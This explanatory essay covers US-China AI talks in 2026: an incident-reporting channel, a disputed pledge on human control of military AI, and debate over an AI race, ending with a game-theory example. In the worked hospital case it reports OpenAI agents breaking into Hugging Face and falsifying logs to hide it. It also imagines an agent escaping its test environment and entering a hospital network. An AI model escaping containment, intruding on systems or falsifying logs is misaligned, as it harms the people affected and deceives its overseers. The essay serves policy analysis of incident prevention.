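The first session of the new dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the session. Xi then met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

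The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The ministry avoided contradicting Trump but continued to write "artificial intelligence".

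The name could matter once the two governments write rules. If "super intelligence" means all AI, as it does for the Trump administration, an alert system for "super intelligence" incidents would cover a faulty model in a power station. If the term keeps its older, narrower sense, a government could avoid reporting an incident by claiming that its system did not qualify. Defining an incident by what happened, whatever the software is called, would remove this problem.

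### Shenzhen, and what Bessent says the leaders agreed

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Back in Washington, he announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and said that "whoever wins SI wins".

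Bessent made the most specific claim. He said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI |
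| September: next session | Due by November | Scheduled for November |
| September: incidents | A channel for AI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| September: the name | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| November: safety | Both want "moderate regulations" | Both should strengthen communication and coordination |
| November: human control | Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomous AI in major military actions | AI always under human control, with no mention of armed forces |
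| November: chips | Bessent: "proper chip restrictions" will be in place | The foreign and commerce ministries oppose the new limits |

The September accounts agree on every practical point, while those from November agree only on a general wish for safety. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the agreement on military decisions. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent said but only weakly confirms it, because China has used the same words about human control since its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The presidents may well have agreed on something like Bessent's version, but the public evidence for this is the word of an official who had good reason to present the trip as a success.

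Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover even a ship's missile defences. "Major military actions" and his later phrase, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", would cover much less. Few generals would want software to start an invasion, so an agreement limited to that would restrain almost no one. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the term used in the 2024 nuclear agreement, because an officer who glances at a recommendation and approves it is still involved.

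Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He said China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Acting that fast is hard to combine with careful human approval. The United States is moving in the same direction, and in September its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

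The next session of the dialogue was due in November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set it for the 27th and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders' summit therefore ended before officials had settled the details of the channel the leaders had announced.

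### How an incident channel would work

The channel is meant to let either government promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reported on 17 November, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's speech a week earlier had also left unclear whether the channel was operating, as VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

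Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts, and earlier ones, because an agent can enter a thousand computers without damaging any of them.

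Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can be expected to report an accident but is unlikely to report an attack it carried out itself. It might still want to report an attack by criminals who used one of its country's models, because the victim may otherwise blame the state.

Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, so that it could warn the other government. Technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes, would then decide whether the incident met the agreed threshold and contact their counterparts if it did. Sisson said both countries' leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

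玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. They still had to decide which incidents a country must report, how soon, with what information, and what would happen if it failed to report. The account also wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk. The question about consequences is the hardest of these, because penalizing a country for not reporting an incident requires some way of finding out that the incident happened.

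The United States and China already have hotlines, but their record is poor. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that their defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call and lacks specialists who could judge an AI incident. Calls on the older hotline between the two capitals went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call to his counterpart, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

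In those crises Beijing may have wanted its silence to express anger. An AI alert is easier to accept, because the recipient can use it to protect its own people. It also needs no conversation, so if the channel carries written messages as well as calls, a government that refuses calls can still read the alert.

### A worked case: an agent in a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. On the first day it copies passwords and damages nothing. On the third day the booking system and patient records fail, and the group turns ambulances away.

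The example is plausible. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Without a channel, Chinese investigators find that the traffic came from servers in the United States. The cause could be criminals, an accident or an American military operation. If the discovery comes during a dispute over Taiwan, some officials will assume it was a military operation and propose doing the same to a hospital or a power grid in the United States.

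If the two governments had a channel, the company could report its missing agent to the US government, which would tell Beijing. A useful message would cover when the agent escaped, what the company had told it to do, how to recognise its traffic and whether the company could shut it down. The hospital could then block the agent, and Chinese officials would have an explanation for what happened other than war.

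The company may not know about the problem, particularly if the agent has falsified its logs, or it may hope to fix it quietly. Chan's threshold would not require Washington to send an alert until the third day, when patients are already suffering, while Triolo's would require one on the first. An American official may also hesitate to explain how the agent got in, because doing so could reveal a weakness that American spies use. Triolo said that the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information.

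Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same one. It could check some details quickly. If the Americans say they will stop the agent at noon and the traffic stops at noon, the Chinese learn that the sender controls the system and is willing to turn it off. Stopping the agent does not prove that the break-in was an accident, but it limits the damage and makes retaliation harder to justify.

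The opposite case may be more difficult. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on their own computers and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio. Bessent says AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, so he presumably wants the channel to cover this. But the Chinese developer may not know who is using its model or how, and Beijing would have nothing to report. The victim would have to ask for help first, and Beijing could offer little more than the developer's knowledge of the model. An alert system in which each side reports on its own models suits American companies better than Chinese ones, because American companies mostly run their best models on their own servers.

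### Talks and chip limits in the same week

The US Commerce Department released its new chip rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury was therefore preparing the AI talks with China while restricting China's AI industry. This looks like a single policy rather than the work of rival agencies.

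American specialists disagree about whether the policy makes sense. According to the news site Domino Theory, some argue that a safety dialogue requires keeping or tightening chip controls, while others argue that it requires loosening them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, thinks China sees America's wish to talk as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls out of the talks, which would avoid this problem by leaving neither side anything to trade for a safety promise.

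China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told Global Times that the United States needed to take "concrete steps" to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. But Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety, and United Daily News reported that preparations for the November session were going ahead. In 2022, by contrast, China suspended several military dialogues and climate talks over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Beijing evidently thought the talks could survive this dispute, though the evidence covers only a week.

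Rivalry is the main reason to have the channel between Washington and Beijing. If an AI agent from a Canadian company shut down an American hospital, officials would telephone Ottawa and nobody would suspect an act of war. Washington and Beijing already suspect each other, and the channel is meant to address that suspicion.

The same suspicion limits what the two sides will tell each other. Cai wants them to exchange methods of testing models, including red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing for an American audience, would not let officials explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could increase the risks. Rivals can probably warn each other after an accident, because warnings reveal relatively little, but working together to prevent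 accidents would require much more trust.

### Thin, unwritten and personal

Critics call the agreements thin, and on paper they are. Three years of meetings have produced a dialogue that has met once, a channel with unpublished rules, and two statements about humans and weapons. McGuire, who is wary of concessions to China, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

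Supporters answer that they never promised more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Modest agreements can also be useful if they are in place before a crisis, since two governments cannot easily work out a reporting procedure while a hospital is shut. That defence depends on officials writing the procedure, because the channel alone does not provide one.

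A different complaint about the agreement on military decisions is that it exists only in Bessent's account. Chinese commanders have no text to obey, and the two governments may remember different promises. One can reply that an unwritten understanding lets leaders say things that military lawyers would spend years watering down. But the understanding still needs to reach the officers who write doctrine, and there is no sign yet that it has. ChinaTalk warns that even announced commitments can fail, citing a pledge from Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington that the two sides could not enforce and that did not last long.

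Trump's own words are the best evidence for the complaint that the arrangement depends on his personal relationship with Xi. In Shenzhen he assured Xi that no problem would arise while the two of them were "in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump will leave office in January 2029. The dialogue is also conducted through trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a dispute over soybeans or tariffs could stop officials from discussing runaway AI.

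The two countries' armed forces offer a better model. Their officers held talks on maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed the agenda for a 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These talks are routine and attract little attention, which probably helps them continue. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, proposes copying their format, with a coordinating group, technical subgroups and a joint review after each incident. But Chinese leaders suspended some military dialogues in 2022, and political leaders could stop an AI working group just as easily.

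### A cover for the race?

The most serious accusation is that the talks let both governments look responsible while they race each other. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. Bessent says the talks exist because America is ahead, and that the answer to dangerous Chinese models is better American ones. China can easily present itself as the more responsible power because, being behind, it has good reason to welcome restraint on the leader. A voter who hears about "joint guardrails" may conclude that the problem is under control.

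Supporters can accept most of this. They want the two countries to keep competing, and Bessent has never claimed otherwise. A warning about an escaped agent is useful to a hospital even if both governments sent officials to the talks mainly for show. The accusation is stronger if the talks reduce pressure for stricter measures that could prevent accidents, such as limits on what companies may train. Trump was unwilling to accept such limits before the talks began, which suggests that the talks have not yet replaced anything he would otherwise have done.

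Bessent's explanation points to a different weakness. If the United States talks only because it leads, it could become less willing to talk as the gap closes, just when both countries have systems capable of more serious accidents. But a country that had lost its lead would have more to fear from its rival's models, and so more reason to want a warning about them. An American government that expected to fall behind would benefit from having the reporting rules in writing before that happened.

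## Is there an AI race, and does talk of one create it?

Two countries are in an AI race if they want the same prize and each goes faster because the other does, so both can work hard on AI without racing. When Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", he assumes that the contest has an end and that China is trying to get there first. The evidence that the United States and China are racing is strong for some prizes and weak for others, and people who argue about "the AI race" often have different prizes in mind.

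CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) said competition over AI was likely to bring "many AI arms races" rather than one. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares a race for economic supremacy to securing oil and a race for military supremacy to building nuclear weapons. Politicians also talk about the lead in AI models, and some experts talk about a race to superintelligence.

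| Race for | What would show that both states are running |
|---|---|
| Market share | Each government promotes AI exports and counts foreign customers as a success |
| Military use | Each spends more on military AI, or relaxes its own checks, because of what the other's forces are doing |
| The best models | Each puts money and chips into getting ahead of the other's models, beyond what it would spend on having good ones |
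| Superintelligence | Each government names it as a goal and concentrates chips and researchers on getting there first |

### Customers, armies and models

The American and Chinese governments are clearly competing for customers. David Sacks defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and Washington runs an export program to bring that about. Beijing promotes companies that make cheaper chips and open-weight models as alternatives to American products, according to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*.

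This contest looks a lot like ordinary trade rivalry, in which the company in second place still makes money. Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that AI products show few network effects, meaning that new users do little to make a product more useful to the others. A customer who prefers a cheaper model next year can usually switch. The economist Liu Gang told Global Times (*AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026) that American and Chinese companies also still work together on robotics, open-source software and putting models to use.

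Evidence that the United States is racing to develop military AI is easy to find. Pete Hegseth said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system might do something its operators did not intend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. China's published defence budget gives no comparable figure. Its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might bring major changes in warfare, and Kitsch Liao similarly thinks China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies. Both states are probably racing to develop military AI, but each knows little about how fast the other is moving.

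The race for the best models is harder to judge because a country that follows closely looks much like one that is trying to win. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's existence helped competitors by proving that the method worked and showing them where to put their effort. A company can follow this way indefinitely at lower cost than the leader without planning to overtake it.

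Chinese leaders do want more than that. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China a world leader in the field by 2030. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party's newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China also announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years.

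An official who talks about high ground and commanding heights is describing a contest, so the race over models can't exist only in American heads. But a country can try to lead in a technology by 2030 in several ways. Kyle Chan says Chinese developers are racing "along other axes", namely efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines. American export controls partly explain that choice, because a company short of chips has to get more out of each one.

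### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The most consequential claim is that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and then superintelligence before the United States does. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither. It is a plan to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The national planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

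Beijing promised in its March 2026 five-year plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national priority. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose" AI, and suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses its makers.

The Chinese government's use of its chips may be better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than its written statements. A state that wanted to reach AGI first by the American method of training ever larger models would have to concentrate computing power in a few places, and China has made no concerted move to do that. Its private companies have also had far less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

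Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will achieve it and thinks a general intelligence needs a body that acts in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical reason for the different approach. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make no sense for them to bet everything on larger models.

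Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that no race to AGI is under way, although the rhetoric has shifted in that direction. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall, they add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. They say China does not seem to be racing, "at any rate in public".

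That caution is necessary because Chinese policy debates are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from published documents and changes in the rules. Beijing denies that it is racing, but it would also deny it if it were racing in secret. However, a secret programme on the American scale would need a large share of the few advanced chips China has, and the companies that lost them would probably notice.

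Some signs point the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some people in the United States had noticed.

Chinese officials joined in these warnings in 2026. Xi told the July conference in Shanghai that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that governments must "forestall loss of control". In September China's main standards body for AI, TC260, wrote in its safety framework that AI showed a "self-accelerating trend", including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these statements and many older ones. MIRI,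 an American institute that warns against building superintelligence, chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the list doesn't show how typical they are.

Nearly all of this official talk is about danger, but it means that Chinese authorities now take seriously the prospect of AI improving itself, which a race to superintelligence would depend on. An official who believes this may happen soon has reason both to want international rules and to fear coming second. An outsider can't tell from the statements which reason will count for more.

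Washington has not been consistent either. It has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in a contest for permanent supremacy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, so a promise to win the race for superintelligence may only be a promise to lead in AI. Several American companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet organised its resources around building it first.

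### An American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* is the main statement of the view that American actors invented the race to superintelligence. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he lists the assumptions behind the race story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He thinks it plausible that AI will reach a point where this happens, but he calls the story fiction because he sees little sign that China is acting on it.

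Transformer traces how the story spread. Its reporter worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a longer paper on the same history. According to this account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was then head of the data company Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

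Government bodies also took up the theme of an AI race. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the commission's evidence "threadbare". The commission's job is to study China, and it was trying to justify a huge programme, so it had every reason to publish good evidence if it had any.

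AI companies also had an interest in talk of a race. OpenAI's proposals for the White House plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of measures ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the "arms race" as a critical asset for American companies because it wins them government patronage. Samm Sacks told Transformer that there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

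But a claim can be true even if the people making it gain from it. These interests explain why so many people in Washington believe in the race on so little information, and they are a good reason to check each claim. The argument that China is not racing to superintelligence has to rest on what China does, and on that basis it is fairly strong. It is also less widely shared than the number of publications suggests, because the main ones have overlapping authors or quote one another.

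### How words could start a race

Talk of an AI race may matter even if it is wrong. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, an early paper on this danger, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and a real race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict between states. They asked researchers to help find other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

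Talk of a race could create one in stages. If American officials said that China was racing for decisive power over everyone else, Chinese officials would expect the United States to act like a country that believes it is in such a race, by restricting exports, spending more and being slow to keep promises. China would then prepare by making its own chips, keeping its research private and treating safety rules as a burden. American officials would take these preparations as proof of their original claim. Nobody would need to lie for this to happen, and each step would look prudent to the people taking it.

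Arbel and Tokson call the belief in an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through what it leads people to do. They say that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned early on that the "arms race" narrative adds risks of its own. Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges people who want the United States to race, arguing that it could easily win while China isn't racing, but that winning may persuade China to start.

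There is some evidence for the middle of this process. Sacks was at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 when the White House published its plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but if it is typical, race talk weakens the officials abroad whom a cautious American government would want to succeed.

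Other evidence from the same months does not fit the theory. China published the AI+ Initiative in August 2025, about a month after the White House plan, and still left out AGI. Beijing's immediate public response to that plan was to propose WAICO. The wording on general AI in the five-year plan came seven months later. It could be a small step in the direction the theory predicts, or a phrase planners added because the subject had become fashionable.

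The effects of race talk are also hard to separate from the effects of policy, because many of Washington's actions alarm Beijing too. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses feed each other, and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Losing access to Nvidia affects a Chinese chip buyer whatever American officials say. In that case, race talk matters mainly because it helped produce the controls, and stopping the escalation would require changing them.

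### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, to which Marc Andreessen later compared DeepSeek's model. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 10 prototype missiles by the middle of 1959, 100 about a year after the first ones, and 500 within two or three years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give higher figures than the other agencies. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

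By September 1961 American satellites had photographed much of Soviet territory, and US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 missile launchers. Historians now generally put the number at about four. The United States had several dozen missiles by then, so the missile gap was in its favour.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. The administration still went ahead with a large expansion, which eventually gave the United States 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built hundreds of missiles, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans, as had been falsely claimed about ten years earlier.

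This is an imperfect example of a claim that makes itself true, because the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to build missiles and would surely have built some whatever Kennedy did. Soviet leaders had also helped to spread the false estimate. Nikita Khrushchev liked to boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American claims about the threat grew partly out of a rival's bluff, and Chinese speeches about commanding heights could also contain some bluff.

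*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares today's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. Wang's testimony about Chinese spending may be an example of such exaggeration. Rhodium's figures for 2026 put data-centre investment in the United States at nearly six times China's spending on AI infrastructure. Wang was speaking about an earlier year and may have meant a different kind of spending, but it is striking that the United States is the one spending more.

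The 1957 missile gap was an error about how many weapons the Soviet Union would have, and satellites could settle the question. American officials today mostly say that the United States is ahead in AI, and analysts can measure that lead reasonably well by testing models. If the officials are wrong about the AI race, they are wrong about what China intends to build, which satellite images can't show.

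### Do states give up rules because of race talk?

Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the fullest argument that talk of a race changes domestic policy. Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, leaves aside whether AI is really an arms race and finds that people use the claim to justify the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means winning first without safety rules and fixing the problems afterwards from a position of strength.

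Abiri argues that dropping rules to gain a lead rests on three assumptions. The lead will last, the rules were slowing developers down enough to matter, and the country will be safer overall, even counting the accidents and attacks the rules would have prevented. He thinks all three are false. On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, but he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules. Findings about pollution limits on factories may not show how safety tests affect laboratories that release a model every few months.

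His American cases are mostly statements by politicians and companies. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without "European-style regulations". Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety within days of taking office, and Sacks said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China.

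The House measure never became law, which suggests that appeals to the race don't always succeed. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, failed in 2024 after a campaign warned it would "let China take the lead on AI". But Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed it because it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Concern about China may have influenced him privately, but the companies that opposed the bill were powerful enough to be heard without mentioning China.

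Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. In 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The final version, published in July, dropped a requirement that companies obtain a licence in advance and relaxed a requirement that AI output be accurate. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the government still required security assessments, registration of algorithms and content that respects "core socialist values". The requirements it dropped or relaxed would have been the hardest for companies to meet, and a government with no rival might have made the same changes after hearing from its industry.

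Talk of a race has led to some regulation. American export controls are among the most demanding AI rules yet written. Democrats in Congress have also argued for guardrails at home by saying that trustworthy products will help America win the race.

These cases show that politicians use the race as an argument, but not how many votes it changed, because the same politicians usually had other reasons to oppose regulation. A survey experiment could get closer by describing AI as a race with China to one randomly chosen group and neutrally to another, then asking both about safety rules. But it would measure the effect on voters, and the decisions are made by ministers and legislators who have heard the argument many times. Counting race terms in parliamentary debates would cover the decision-makers, but a government already planning to deregulate would talk about the race more, so the words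 might be a result of the policy.

### Would dropping the word change anything?

History supports the view that the rivalry came first. Taiwan, trade and military power in the Pacific divided the United States and China before either cared much about AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that an AGI race will intensify as part of that wider competition. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves said in 2018 that race rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of its goals for global leadership. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from that announcement.

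Supporters of racing usually go further and claim that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* criticises their habit of leaving this assumption unstated. The claim is plausible for market share, since selling abroad has been Chinese policy for decades, but much less certain for superintelligence. If a state hasn't yet committed itself, others might still push it towards racing or away from it.

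American policy under the last two presidents also suggests that talk of a race affects decisions less than its critics fear. Biden's advisers believed in the race and concluded that Washington should keep chips from China, but Biden also required safety reports from American developers and agreed with Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Trump's adviser David Sacks believed in the race too, but concluded that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. By November 2026 the administration he had served was tightening the controls again. Belief in a race has been used to justify all of these policies, so it can't have caused any one of them by itself.

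Changing the wording is harder than it sounds. A Lowy Institute article by a sceptic of decisive advantage rejects "winning the AI race" because there is no clear end point or medal for first place. It suggests that both countries should try to "win the AI future", which keeps the language of winning but allows both to succeed.

Talk of an AI race makes contact between the United States and China politically riskier for the people involved. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. Within months Bessent was leading American talks with China on AI. A Treasury secretary who has called China the threat can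 meet Chinese officials without much criticism, but this may be harder for a senator or scientist who has not.

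## Would racing serve a state's own interests?

Even if the United States and China are not yet racing to superintelligence, each government may have to decide whether to start. The usual argument for racing is that a state that holds back while its rival goes ahead could end up at the rival's mercy. Since late 2024, several scholars have accepted that states put their own interests first but argued that racing would still be a mistake.

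### How beliefs about risk decide the game

The example below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Two states can each race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6, the value of slower and safer progress. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth nothing. A disaster, such as losing control of the system, subtracts 20 from each state's payoff, whichever state caused it.

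A state that races alone wins unless it causes a disaster, which happens with chance q. On average it gets 10 × (1 − q) − 20 × q, or 10 − 30q. The state that holds back gets −20q, because it suffers in the disaster and gains nothing if the other state wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win and the chance of disaster is r, so each gets 5 × (1 − r) − 20 × r, or 5 − 25r.

| Chances of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
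|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05, r = 0.10 | 6 | 8.5 | −1 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 0.20, r = 0.30 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 | Stag hunt |
| q = 0.20, r = 0.45 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −6.25 | Holding back is always best |

With the risks in the first row, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8.5 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.5 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2.5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

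In the second row, each state does best by copying the other. Racing against a cautious rival yields only 4, less than mutual restraint, so neither state would race if it trusted the other to hold back. But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because −2.5 is better than −4. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to do the same.

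In the third row, a two-sided race is so dangerous that a state should hold back even while its rival races. The rival could still cause a disaster alone, but joining the race would make one more likely.

The prize and the damage a disaster would do are the same in all three rows. Only the chances of disaster differ. Nobody knows these chances for superintelligence, so governments have to act on their beliefs, which may not be the same. If Washington believed the first row and Beijing the second, Washington would race. Beijing would then race too, although it would otherwise have kept an agreement to hold back.

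### The best case for racing

The simplest defence of racing is that disaster is unlikely. On the payoffs above, racing against a cautious rival is worthwhile when q is below about 13 per cent. Joining a rival's race is worthwhile when r is below 0.2 + 0.8q, which is 24 per cent if q is 5 per cent. A government that puts the danger at a few per cent is right to race, and right to expect a rival with the same view to break a promise to hold back.

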